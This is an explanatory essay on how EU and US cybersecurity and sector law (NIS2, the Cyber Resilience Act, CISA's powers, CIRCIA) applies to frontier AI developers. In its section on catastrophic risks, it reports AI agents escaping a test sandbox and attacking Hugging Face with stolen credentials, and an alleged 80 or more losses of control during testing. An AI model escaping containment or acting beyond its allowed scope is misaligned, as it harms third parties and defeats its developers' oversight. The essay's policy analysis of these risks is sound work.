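# How far existing cybersecurity, product liability and sector law governs frontier AI risks

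## The question, the risks and four tests for any law

In the debate about advanced AI, "existing law" means law that was not written for AI models, such as cybersecurity rules, product liability, medical-device regulation, bank supervision and export controls. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and people attribute some very large dangers to them. How much of that danger does existing law already govern?

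Suppose a company trains a model skilled enough at breaking into computer networks to help someone attack a power grid, in a country where no statute mentions such models. Which laws already bind the company, the attacker and the grid operator?

Criminal law clearly covers the attacker, since breaking into a network without permission is a crime almost everywhere, whatever tool the intruder used. But it does little to deter an attacker who works for a hostile government and never travels. The grid operator has legal duties too. In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires electricity companies to manage their cyber risks, and large power companies in the United States must follow mandatory security standards. It is harder to say how the law applies to the company that trained the model, because it didn't break into the network or run the grid, and most of its customers use the same model for ordinary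 programming. The questions are whether any law required the company to test the model first or hold it back, and whether any law will make it pay.

Assuming a country without an AI statute is a simplification. The EU's AI Act, for example, places duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models. But setting such statutes aside makes the older laws easier to judge. Some people think general law is enough if properly enforced. Others disagree, including Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who expected in *Frontier AI Regulation* that sector-specific rules would be useful but would miss some of the most severe risks.

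### The model and the people around it

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. The model's abilities come from training rather than from instructions written by engineers. Training adjusts the "weights", the strengths of the connections inside a very large network, until the network does well on examples.

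The developer may therefore not know everything its model can do. Anderljung and colleagues call this the unexpected capabilities problem, in which dangerous abilities can appear without warning, during development or after release, and go unnoticed. Much product regulation starts from what the maker says a product is for, which is awkward when the product may have abilities its maker doesn't know about.

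*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models by comparison with other models, as the most capable of the broadly trained models on which other applications are built. Anderljung and colleagues define them by potential danger, as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to severely threaten public safety. They chose "could" because the precautions they wanted would have to begin before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. They suggested the amount of computation used in training as a first rough marker, and conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

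The relative definition is simpler and is the usual one, but the models it covers change over time. Bommasani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of a frontier model in March 2025. By December 2026, a fair example is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A law that covered only the current frontier would no longer cover o3, although o3 can do everything it could do before.

Four parties are involved when a model leads to harm. The developer trains the model and decides on its release. A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, puts it into a product or uses it in its own operations. The user types the request or sets the model to work. The victim suffers the harm and often has had no dealings with the other three, which matters in law because the victim then has no contract with them to rely on.

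Real cases can leave one of the four roles empty or give one party two roles. In the grid example the attacker is the user, and there may be no deployer if the attacker used the developer's own chatbot. The grid operator is a victim, and it may also be a deployer if it runs AI in its control room. The developer may also have no role after releasing a model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one is monitoring them.

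### Three catastrophic risks

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or of damage on at least a national scale. Three such risks dominate the discussion of frontier models: help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattack, and loss of human control over AI. In the first two, the model makes a person who intends harm more capable, while the third can occur without anyone intending harm.

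Most of the evidence on weapons concerns risks that developers could not rule out. General-purpose models can already supply expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. These safeguards do not prove that the models are dangerous. A novice would still need materials, equipment and some skill with both, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to say how much those obstacles still hold people back. But the developers raised these doubts even though they had a commercial interest in finding no risk.

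The evidence on cyberattack is newer and more direct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks and has models try to break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results for the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title broke through in every run they completed, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

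AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off. The results therefore show the abilities that the safeguards hold back, which someone might gain by stealing the weights or finding a reliable way round the safeguards. They do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions. The tests also used a simulated network, whereas a working power company has staff who may notice something odd. Even so, *Cyber chief*, a warning to British organisations from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blames years of cheap technology for leaving old weaknesses in place for AI to find.

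At the start of 2026, loss of control looked like the most speculative risk. Bengio and colleagues use the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities to bring this about, but their evidence stopped before December 2025. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment (a "sandbox") and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to OpenAI's account, reported in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

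California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, that OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, and that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations in a case that has barely begun. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organisations and published its own technical report and an independent one (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

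The complaint uses "loss of control" more loosely than Bengio and colleagues, who reserve it for situations with no path back. This attack ended after two and a half days. But the July incident had elements of the larger worry on a small scale, because agents did what nobody had told them to do, outside the place where they were supposed to be, without their developer knowing. There was also no deployer or outside user between the developer and the victim.

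### Source, target and compensation

Law can address a danger of this kind in three ways. It can govern the source by requiring the developer to test its model, guard it, or keep it off the market. It can harden the target by requiring the grid operator to patch its systems and keep a working backup. Or it can provide compensation afterwards by giving the victim a claim for money.

The California complaint is partly an argument about which of these to rely on most. The California Attorney General contends that businesses, governments and ordinary internet users should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves against AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is an argument for governing the source, and there is also an economic case for doing so, since one developer can fix a sandbox more cheaply than every organisation with an internet connection can prepare for what might come out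 of it.

The advantage of hardening the target is that it works regardless of who the attacker is or which model they used. A well-defended grid is harder to break into with a foreign model, a stolen one, or one that anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues expect developers' safeguards to fail some of the time, and they count stronger critical infrastructure among the measures that help a society absorb the failures. Hardening is more limited against the other two risks. An electricity company can buy better security, but everyone is a potential target of a new pathogen, so there is no comparable list of organisations to harden.

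Compensation is the oldest of the three jobs and the least suited to catastrophe. It helps only victims who survive, can identify the responsible company, and find it able to pay. The prospect of paying also encourages companies to be careful, and for ordinary accidents this may be more important than the compensation itself. This incentive weakens as the possible damage exceeds what the company can pay. For example, a firm that ten billion dollars in damages would bankrupt has no additional financial reason to avoid causing another hundred billion.

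One law can do more than one of these jobs. California is relying on its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which is specific to AI. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, repayment of money that people lost, and the profits from the practices it calls risky. It also seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it works. If the court agrees, a law that was used only after an attack will govern the source from then on.

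### The four tests

Sorting laws by job still leaves open whether a given law would do anything in a given case. Four questions settle most of that.

1. Whom does the law bind? A duty on hospitals does nothing to a developer, even if every hospital in the country uses its model.
2. What triggers it? The trigger might be a sale, an export, a medical purpose or an injury.
3. When does it act? An ex ante duty, such as testing or approval, applies before any harm. Ex post liability is an obligation to pay once harm has happened.
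4. What can it compel? The answers run from a written report, through a fine or a recall, to a flat prohibition.

The fourth question is what the law requires the company to do. It is easy to skip, because a law that reaches the right company at the right time can look sufficient. In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War, to make the developers of powerful models report to the US Commerce Department on their training, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. The order bound developers and applied before any harm occurred, but it only required them to provide information. A developer with alarming test results had to report them but could then carry on. The order has since been rescinded.

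Export controls are stronger on this point, since they can make a transfer unlawful without a licence; the US government issued an export-control order against the developer Anthropic in June 2026. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while Biden's order was in force, reviews eleven groups of existing US powers to see whether they could support a full system in which the government would track and license AI hardware and the creation and spread of frontier models. It concludes that they could not, though several could supply part of it.

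Car safety law illustrates the four questions. In the United States, federal safety standards bind the companies that make or import cars, while drivers' duties come from state traffic law. Making or importing a car for sale triggers the law, as does discovering a safety defect in cars already on the road. The standards apply before the sale, since the maker must certify that the car meets them. The defect rules apply later, but often before most of the injuries the defect would have caused. The federal road-safety agency can order a recall and make the company fix the defect for free. It does not approve each model in advance, whereas an EU authority does.

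Neither system compensates the person in the wheelchair. Liability law and insurance do that, while crash barriers and speed limits are roughly equivalent to hardening the target.

The second question matters a great deal. The American standards do not cover a prototype that a carmaker drives only on its private track, because the company has not made it for sale. This limit is sensible for cars, since a prototype can rarely hurt anyone beyond the fence. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions that OpenAI was still testing, so a rule triggered by sale would not have covered them.

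## NIS2 and the EU's cybersecurity rules

NIS2, formally *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), is the European Union's main law for protecting potential targets from cyberattacks. It replaced a narrower 2016 directive on the security of network and information systems (NIS). In the power-grid example, it binds the grid operator and might also bind the company that trained the model, though it was not written with such companies in mind. It dates from 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and does not include AI developers as a category.

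### Whom it binds

NIS2 binds an organisation only if it is one of the types of entity listed in the directive's annexes and is large enough.

The annexes cover 18 sectors. Annex I contains the eleven "of high criticality": energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, IT management for businesses, public administration and space. Annex II adds postal services, waste management, chemicals, food, some manufacturing, digital providers and research. Each sector has its own list of the types of organisation covered. The electricity entries include producers, suppliers, grid operators and companies that run charging points, but not a software firm that sells to them.

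Among the types of organisation listed in its annexes, NIS2 usually covers those that are medium-sized or larger. Under the EU's standard definition, that means at least 50 staff, or a turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. Some types are covered whatever their size, such as public telecoms networks, domain-name registries and central government. Size also doesn't matter if an organisation's failure could seriously affect public safety or spread across borders, so a small but vital water company can be covered. This second exception applies only to types already in the annexes, so a member state can't use it to add a company of any other type. To go further, it would need its own stricter law, which the directive permits.

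NIS2's duties apply for as long as an organisation of the right type and size does business in the EU, even if there has been no sale, defect or accident. Banks and other financial firms mostly follow a separate regulation, DORA, instead.

### What covered entities must do

Article 21 requires entities to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the network and information systems they use. Ten kinds of measure are compulsory, including risk analysis, incident handling, backups and crisis plans, the handling of software vulnerabilities, staff training, access control and encryption policies, and procedures for checking whether the measures work.

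How much an entity must do under each heading depends on the state of the art, the cost, the entity's size and exposure, and the damage an incident could do to society. The directive sets no deadline for installing security patches, which is useful when threats change quickly because the standard can tighten without an amendment. A grid operator that took three weeks to fix a serious flaw may have been acting appropriately in 2022 but may be in breach for the same delay in 2026. But the vagueness also makes it hard for an operator to tell in advance whether it complies, and an authority that wants to punish it has to show that its measures fell short of what was proportionate.

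One of the ten measures, supply-chain security, reaches developers indirectly. A covered entity must consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, including how securely the supplier develops its products. If a grid operator installs a frontier model in its control room, the developer becomes a supplier and can expect questions about its security. The operator has to ask whether the product is safe to install, not what an attacker could do with the same model. If the operator doesn't use the model, it has no contract with the developer and no reason to ask it anything.

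Article 23 requires entities to report significant incidents, meaning those that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the entity, or considerable damage to others. A grid operator that discovers a serious intrusion, for example, must send the national authority, or its computer emergency team, an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity within 72 hours. A final report, with the likely cause, is due within a month of that notification. The authority should reply to the early warning within a day where possible, with advice if the operator asks for it. The act of reporting cannot increase the operator's liability.

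Near misses are outside the compulsory scheme. Anyone may report one voluntarily, including organisations that NIS2 doesn't bind.

### Supervision and penalties

NIS2 divides its covered entities into "essential" and "important". Their security and reporting duties are the same, but the authorities treat them differently.

| | Essential entities | Important entities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | Large organisation in an Annex I sector | Medium-sized organisation in Annex I, or any covered one in Annex II |
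| Supervision | Inspections, random checks and regular audits, with or without a suspected breach | Action once there is evidence or an indication of a breach |
| Maximum fine, which national law may set higher | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Last resort | Temporary suspension of a licence or certificate, or a temporary ban on the chief executive | Neither |

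Some of these powers are stronger than fines. Even before anything has gone wrong, an authority can give an essential entity binding instructions on how to prevent an incident, with a deadline, and can appoint an officer to monitor its compliance. NIS2 therefore does well on the fourth test, what a law can compel, for the organisations it covers.

The directive also makes boards responsible for cybersecurity. Directors must approve the security measures, oversee them and take training, and national law must make it possible to hold them liable if the entity breaks Article 21. National law need not make them liable to outsiders. NIS2 creates no claim for victims and the fines go to the state, so a family that loses heating in a blackout gets no money under the directive.

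### National laws and the January 2026 proposal

NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national legislation, which many countries were slow to pass. The deadline was 17 October 2024, and six weeks later 23 of the 27 member states had still not fully written the directive into national law, according to the European Commission's *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive* (2024). The Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026) reported that the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice on 8 July 2026. The four were more than 20 months late, and the Commission wanted each to pay a lump sum as well as daily penalties until it complied, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*.

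Under settled EU case law, a state that has not put a directive into national law cannot enforce it against a private company. Authorities in the four countries therefore could not fine a privately owned electricity company for breaking NIS2, although the company might still have duties under laws based on the 2016 directive.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive amending Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2026), published on 20 January as COM(2026) 13, would amend NIS2, mostly to reduce paperwork. Annex I companies just above medium size, which the EU calls small mid-caps (fewer than 750 staff), would generally become "important" instead of "essential", with lighter supervision. Companies could use a security certificate to prove compliance, and authorities could not then audit them on the points it covers. The directive would no longer cover electricity producers with a capacity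 of 1 megawatt or less.

The proposal would expand the rules in a few places. They would also cover operators of undersea data cables and providers of the EU's digital identity wallets. Victims of a serious ransomware attack would have to tell the authorities, on request, whether they paid, how much and to whom. Governments would need policies for moving to encryption that quantum computers can't break. The proposal does not add AI developers as a category, although its opening page mentions state-backed attackers who use AI.

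The proposal changes nothing until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text. The same is true of a separate bill on digital rules that would let companies file their incident reports through a single entry point. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' position on that bill on 21 October, but the bill is not yet law.

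### Does NIS2 cover a frontier developer?

A frontier developer easily meets NIS2's size threshold, so the question is whether it is one of the listed types of entity. Five types are worth checking.

The NIS2 category that best fits a frontier AI developer is "cloud computing service provider". The directive defines a cloud service as one that lets customers remotely access and administer, on demand, a flexible pool of shared computing resources. Its preamble counts software and applications among those resources, includes software sold as a service, and describes many users sharing the same equipment while the provider processes each one's work separately. Businesses use frontier models in a similar way, sending requests over the internet to the developer's servers, paying for what they use, and getting more capacity when they need it.

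The phrase "on-demand administration" in the definition of a cloud service is hard to apply to chatbots. The preamble explains it as the customer's ability to obtain computing capability, such as server time or storage, without dealing with the provider's staff. Someone who types a question into a chatbot isn't administering anything. In 2021, the law firm Gowling WLG thought a very similar definition in a draft was narrow. A developer's platform where business customers store files, run code and set their own limits therefore looks like a cloud service, but it is doubtful that a consumer chatbot on its own is one. Publishing a model's weights for download is not a cloud service, because users run the model on machines other than the developer's.

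Frontier models are trained on large computing clusters, but a developer that trains them in its own buildings is not a "data centre service provider" under NIS2, because the preamble excludes data centres that a company runs for its own purposes. If the developer rents the space or the machines, the company providing them may be a covered entity, and its duties would then protect some of what the developer keeps there.

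A "managed service provider" installs, runs or maintains other organisations' IT systems, on site or remotely. Selling access to a model doesn't meet this definition. A developer that sends its own engineers to run AI agents inside a customer's network might qualify. A developer that sells an ongoing service of finding and fixing customers' security flaws might also qualify, since the directive has a separate category for managed security services. When the customer runs the agent, the developer looks more like an ordinary software supplier.

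"Digital providers" are online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. A chatbot is not a social network in the directive's sense, because its users talk to the model and not to one another. A chatbot that searches the whole web and returns results is much closer to a search engine. NIS2 could therefore cover a developer with a popular search feature, although that feature has little to do with concerns about the model.

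The last category that might apply is the "research organisation", whose primary goal must be applied research or experimental development for commercial use. This describes a young laboratory that has not yet sold anything, but perhaps few others. A company with many millions of customers would say its primary goal is to serve them, even if it spends most of its money on research.

Most frontier developers are based outside the EU, so it also matters which member state has jurisdiction over them. For a cloud provider, it is the one where the provider mainly makes its cybersecurity decisions. If it makes them outside the EU, jurisdiction falls to the member state where it carries out cybersecurity operations or, failing that, where it has the most employees. A US developer with all its security staff in California and its largest EU office in Dublin would therefore fall under the jurisdiction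 of Ireland, one of the four countries in the July court case. A cloud provider with no EU office must appoint a representative in a member state where it offers its service. If it doesn't, any member state where it provides the service can take action against it.

These rules for foreign firms cover cloud, data centre, managed service and digital providers, but not research organisations. If a laboratory in San Francisco has no establishment in the EU, no member state has jurisdiction over it under NIS2, even if it meets the definition of a research organisation. The January proposal would extend the duty to appoint a representative to every essential or important entity that offers services in the EU, but a laboratory that offers no services there would still not be covered.

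No EU or national authority appears to have said publicly whether NIS2 covers frontier developers. The Commission's documents describe the directive as a law for critical sectors and leave frontier models to the AI Act. The most defensible reading is that a developer with a business platform in the EU is probably a cloud provider, and an essential entity if it is large. It would be covered because of how it sells its model, regardless of how dangerous the model is. A company that kept a more dangerous model to itself and sold nothing in the EU would probably have no obligations under NIS2.

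### What the duty would protect

If an authority treated a developer as a cloud provider, the duty in Article 21 would extend beyond the servers that answer customers to the clusters where the developer trains and stores its models, because the article covers all the systems an entity uses "for their operations or for the provision of their services". Those clusters hold the weights, and a thief who copied them would have the model outside the developer's control.

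NIS2 could help a good deal against the theft of model weights. The directive counts an event that compromises the confidentiality of stored data as an incident, which includes such a theft. A Commission regulation of October 2024, which details the rules for cloud providers and similar firms, treats the theft of an entity's trade secrets as a significant incident, so the developer would have to send a warning within 24 hours. An authority could also inspect the developer's access controls before any theft and order improvements, which few existing laws allow.

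The duty does not cover what the model can do for its users. If a customer persuades the model to help with an attack on a hospital, the developer's own systems are not compromised, so only the hospital has an incident to report. An authority could not use Article 21 to demand tests for dangerous abilities, require the model to refuse certain requests, or delay a release. The duty also does not cover help with biological weapons, since a model can give a novice good laboratory advice without compromising any computer.

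The nearest thing to an exception is a rule on "significant cyber threats". When such a threat could affect an entity's customers, the entity must tell them, where applicable, what they can do about it, and an authority can order it to do so. A developer whose new model is very good at breaking into networks might conceivably have to warn its own customers, but under this rule it would not have to warn a grid operator that isn't a customer.

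An AI agent that escapes from a test environment is a harder case. Article 21 is aimed at failings such as weak separation between a test system and the rest of the network, and an agent that uses stolen passwords inside the developer's network compromises it just as a human intruder would. But if the agent goes straight to the internet and does its damage elsewhere, the developer could argue that the incident is the victim's rather than its own. Article 21 also requires covered entities to limit the impact of incidents "on other services", which an authority could cite in response.

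### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation from 2024, binds companies that make technology, whereas NIS2 binds organisations that use it. The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network, such as routers, industrial controllers and phone apps. Makers must design these products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and fix new flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. Unlike NIS2, the Act applies directly, without each member state having to pass its own law.

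The Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the maker designed it, or is responsible for it, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. A developer's desktop or phone app is a product, and it can't answer a question without the model on the developer's servers, so the hosted model probably counts as part of the app. A model that customers reach only through a website or a programming interface is different, because the Act's preamble leaves stand-alone cloud services to NIS2. This makes the doubt about NIS2's cloud definition more important.

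The Act may not cover some downloadable models. It applies to software that a company supplies commercially, and it largely exempts free, open-source software from which the supplier makes no money. It is also unsettled whether a file of model weights counts as software, because the Act's definition refers to computer code and the file is a very long list of numbers.

The Act takes effect in stages. From 11 September 2026, makers must report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents that affect those products, with a first warning due within 24 hours, as under NIS2. Their other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, but the design and repair duties generally apply to those products only if the maker substantially modifies them after that date. This matters for electricity companies,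 whose control equipment can stay in service for decades.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a regulator can order a maker to correct, withdraw or recall an insecure product, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. These are strong powers over a developer's app, but they concern weaknesses in the product. A model that writes excellent attack code is not defective in the Act's sense. Some weaknesses involve the model itself, such as prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page hijacks an AI system that reads it. The Commission's 2026 plan for AI and cybersecurity leaves these to the AI Act.

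### The July 2026 Action Plan

That plan is the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 7 July. It accepts that the abilities of frontier AI have changed the threat, and expects criminals to get access to them over time as open models improve. It still concludes that the EU has the right laws, and describes the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 and DORA as together forming a framework that, "if implemented effectively, is robust to technological and threat developments".

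Under the plan, operators of critical services should revise their approach to risk. They should expect more frequent and larger AI-powered attacks, and install patches sooner after release, even on complex systems. They should also limit how far an intruder can move inside a network, and start using AI, including open models, to find their own weaknesses. National authorities are to take advanced AI into account when they supervise.

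The plan is a policy paper and creates no new legal duties. It sets out how operators and regulators should now interpret the existing terms "appropriate" and "state of the art". An operator that ignores the plan is not automatically in breach of NIS2, but after an attack it would find it harder to argue that slow patching was proportionate, because the Commission had publicly warned against it.

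The Commission has even fewer rules to enforce on access to the most capable models. Some developers give their strongest cyber models only to selected organisations, and in the plan, the Commission complains that European operators can't see how these are chosen. Its response is a "blueprint" for granting access, due by the end of 2026, which will place no new obligations on developers.

The case for calling NIS2 "robust" rests on the flexibility of Article 21, which is sound. A rule that required particular software or a 30-day patching schedule would already be obsolete. The claim is weakest where it depends on implementation. The Commission published the plan on 7 July and took four member states to court the next day for not having implemented NIS2. Robust law also doesn't guarantee robust networks, because an operator can take every proportionate measure and still be breached by a strong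 enough attacker. The Commission made its claim five months before AISI published its results on the hardened simulated network.

According to the plan, AI is improving faster at finding software flaws than at repairing them, which favours attackers. Duties on operators cannot solve this problem, because NIS2 can make a grid operator install a patch quickly only once someone has written it. Much of the vulnerable code is open-source software that volunteers maintain. The plan cites a study by Black Duck, which sells tools for finding such flaws, that found a high-risk or critical flaw in about 80% of the codebases in critical-infrastructure industries. The Commission's remedies, which have yet to produce results, are a prize-style "Grand Challenge" for automated repair and a pilot scheme in which companies and governments volunteer staff or AI tools to open-source projects.

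## What the US cybersecurity agency CISA can require

No general cybersecurity law like NIS2 applies to an American electricity company. Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018, within the Department of Homeland Security, to protect federal networks and help the owners of critical infrastructure protect theirs. CISA can order a federal department to install a patch by a given date, but it can't give that order to an electricity company, a hospital or an AI developer. It mostly offers them warnings, advice and free scans of their networks, all of which they can decline.

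CISA used to have one strong power over private companies. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, it inspected high-risk chemical plants, approved their security plans, and could fine a plant or shut it down. Congress let that programme lapse in July 2023.

| Instrument | Statute | Whom it binds | What CISA can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding and emergency directives | Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), as amended | Federal civilian agencies | Patching, removal or disconnection of products |
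| Subpoena to identify owners | Homeland Security Act, as amended by the defence authorisation act for 2021 | Companies that hold customer records, typically internet providers | The name and contact details of a vulnerable system's owner |
| Incident reports | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) | Covered entities, once a final rule takes effect | A report, and records if the company doesn't send one |
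| Information sharing | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Nobody | Nothing |

### Directives to federal agencies

By law, federal civilian agencies must follow CISA's directives. A 2021 directive created a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and gave agencies two weeks to fix most new entries. CISA can also act within hours. In December 2020, after intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network-management program, CISA told agencies to disconnect the affected versions immediately.

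The directives don't apply to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or national security systems, which have their own rules. They don't bind private companies either, although many use the catalogue to decide what to patch first.

A directive can still affect a developer that supplies federal agencies. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. CISA could probably use the same power to make agencies stop using a particular AI model or cut off its access to their networks. The developer would lose some federal customers but could keep selling the model to everyone else.

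### The subpoena for owners of vulnerable systems

When CISA scans the internet, it sometimes finds exposed equipment, such as a water pump controller, whose owner it cannot identify. The internet provider knows, but privacy law generally stops it from giving customers' details to the government without a legal demand. Congress therefore gave CISA a narrow subpoena power. CISA can use it when it has found a specific vulnerability in the kind of system that critical infrastructure relies on and has no other way to identify the owner. The power does not cover home computers and routers. If the provider refuses to comply, the Justice Department can go to court to enforce the subpoena.

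CISA must then notify the owner within seven days and state in the notice that responding is voluntary. An owner who reads the notice and leaves the pump controller exposed has not broken any CISA rule. CISA also cannot use the subpoena to investigate a model, because it only yields the identity of whoever runs a vulnerable machine.

### CIRCIA and its unfinished rule

CIRCIA is the closest US equivalent to the reporting duties in NIS2. It requires covered entities to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The reports are meant to help CISA spot patterns and warn the next targets early.

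Congress passed the Act in March 2022 but left CISA to define who and what it covers, and the duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final one. At public meetings in June 2026, many participants asked CISA to narrow the rule. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie 2026) reports that officials asked them for specific wording but did not commit to any changes.

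The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). CISA had not published it by early December. A review can take up to 90 days, and major federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so private companies are unlikely to have to report to CISA under the Act before 2027.

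The 2024 proposal remains the best guide to what the rule will contain. Fein and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, expect the requirements to change little. However, the way the rule fits with other reporting laws may change. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into this, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

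### Whom the proposal would cover

Under CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), a covered entity must belong to one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors and either exceed the federal size limit for a small business or meet a sector-specific criterion. The limits vary by industry, generally between 100 and 1,500 employees or between $2.25 million and $47 million in annual revenue, according to *New Federal Cybersecurity Reporting Rules are on Their Way* by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

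The sector criteria add smaller organisations whose failure would matter, such as community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, hospitals with at least 100 beds, and school districts with at least 1,000 students.

The sectors are very broad. CISA takes their membership from plans that government and industry drew up together, which include restaurants, casinos and office buildings. The proposal, as quoted in JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*, puts the "overwhelming majority" of US entities in at least one sector, but the size limits exclude most of them. CISA estimated that the rule may cover 316,000 entities by 2033, at a total compliance cost of about $1.4 billion, according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. Many participants in the June meetings wanted CISA to drop the size test, which would leave only the sector criteria.

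### What counts as an incident

The proposal defines a cyber incident as an occurrence that actually jeopardises an information system, or the information on it, "without lawful authority". A covered entity must report the incident if it leads to any one of four results:

1. a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the entity's systems
2. a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
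3. a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods or services
4. unauthorised access that came through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider.

For example, a company would have to report ransomware that locked it out of its industrial control system, but not a phishing email that its filters blocked. The harm must have happened, whereas NIS2 also covers incidents that could cause severe disruption. If an operator caught an intruder just before they reached the controls of a power station, the intrusion might therefore go unreported.

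The duty to report does not depend on the attacker's methods. Congress told CISA to consider how novel or sophisticated an attack was, but CISA decided not to use this as a test, because an old technique that still works is also worth a warning. This suits attacks that use AI, since the victim would not have to work out whether a model was involved before reporting. The report must describe the attacker's techniques and the flaws they exploited, so over time CISA might learn how AI is changing attacks, at least where victims can tell it was used.

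### How CISA would enforce it

If CISA has reason to believe that a company failed to report, it can send the company a request for information, which can't be appealed. If the company doesn't reply adequately, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, no sooner than 72 hours after the request. The company then has seven days to ask the director to withdraw the subpoena. If the company still refuses to comply, the Justice Department can sue, and a federal court can punish the company for contempt. CISA can also refer the company to officials who decide whether it may keep its federal contracts. The proposal includes no fine for a late report, and CISA can't subpoena state or local governments.

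A company's main incentive to report on time is that the law protects the information it reports. Regulators can't base enforcement action on the contents of the report, and the public can't obtain it under freedom of information law. If CISA has to subpoena the information instead, it can pass it to prosecutors and regulators.

CIRCIA does not require anyone to secure their systems. A covered entity with poor defences would comply fully if it reported every intrusion within 72 hours and kept its records of each incident for at least two years.

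### Would an AI developer have to report?

Under the 2024 proposal, a large frontier developer would almost certainly be a covered entity. AI is not one of the 16 sectors, but information technology is, and that sector very likely includes companies that sell software and online computing services. The largest developers also far exceed the size limits.

Two of the sector criteria could apply to a developer of any size. One covers companies that knowingly provide software or IT services to the federal government. The other covers makers of software that is designed to run with elevated privileges or has privileged access to computing resources. Such software could include an AI agent that administers customers' machines. A new lab with a few dozen staff and no product might meet none of the criteria. It is unclear whether the rule would apply to companies outside the United States.

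A developer would clearly have to report the theft of its model weights. The examples in CISA's proposal include deliberate, unauthorised copying of sensitive data, including by downloading it to a flash drive, so theft by an employee would count. The government would learn within 72 hours of the theft's discovery that a dangerous model had been stolen, but CISA could not have ordered the developer to secure the model better beforehand.

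As under NIS2, the developer would generally not have to report harm that a customer does with the model, whether through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Under the proposal, a service provider whose customers are victims of an incident would have to report it only if the provider is itself a covered entity and suffers one of the four results.

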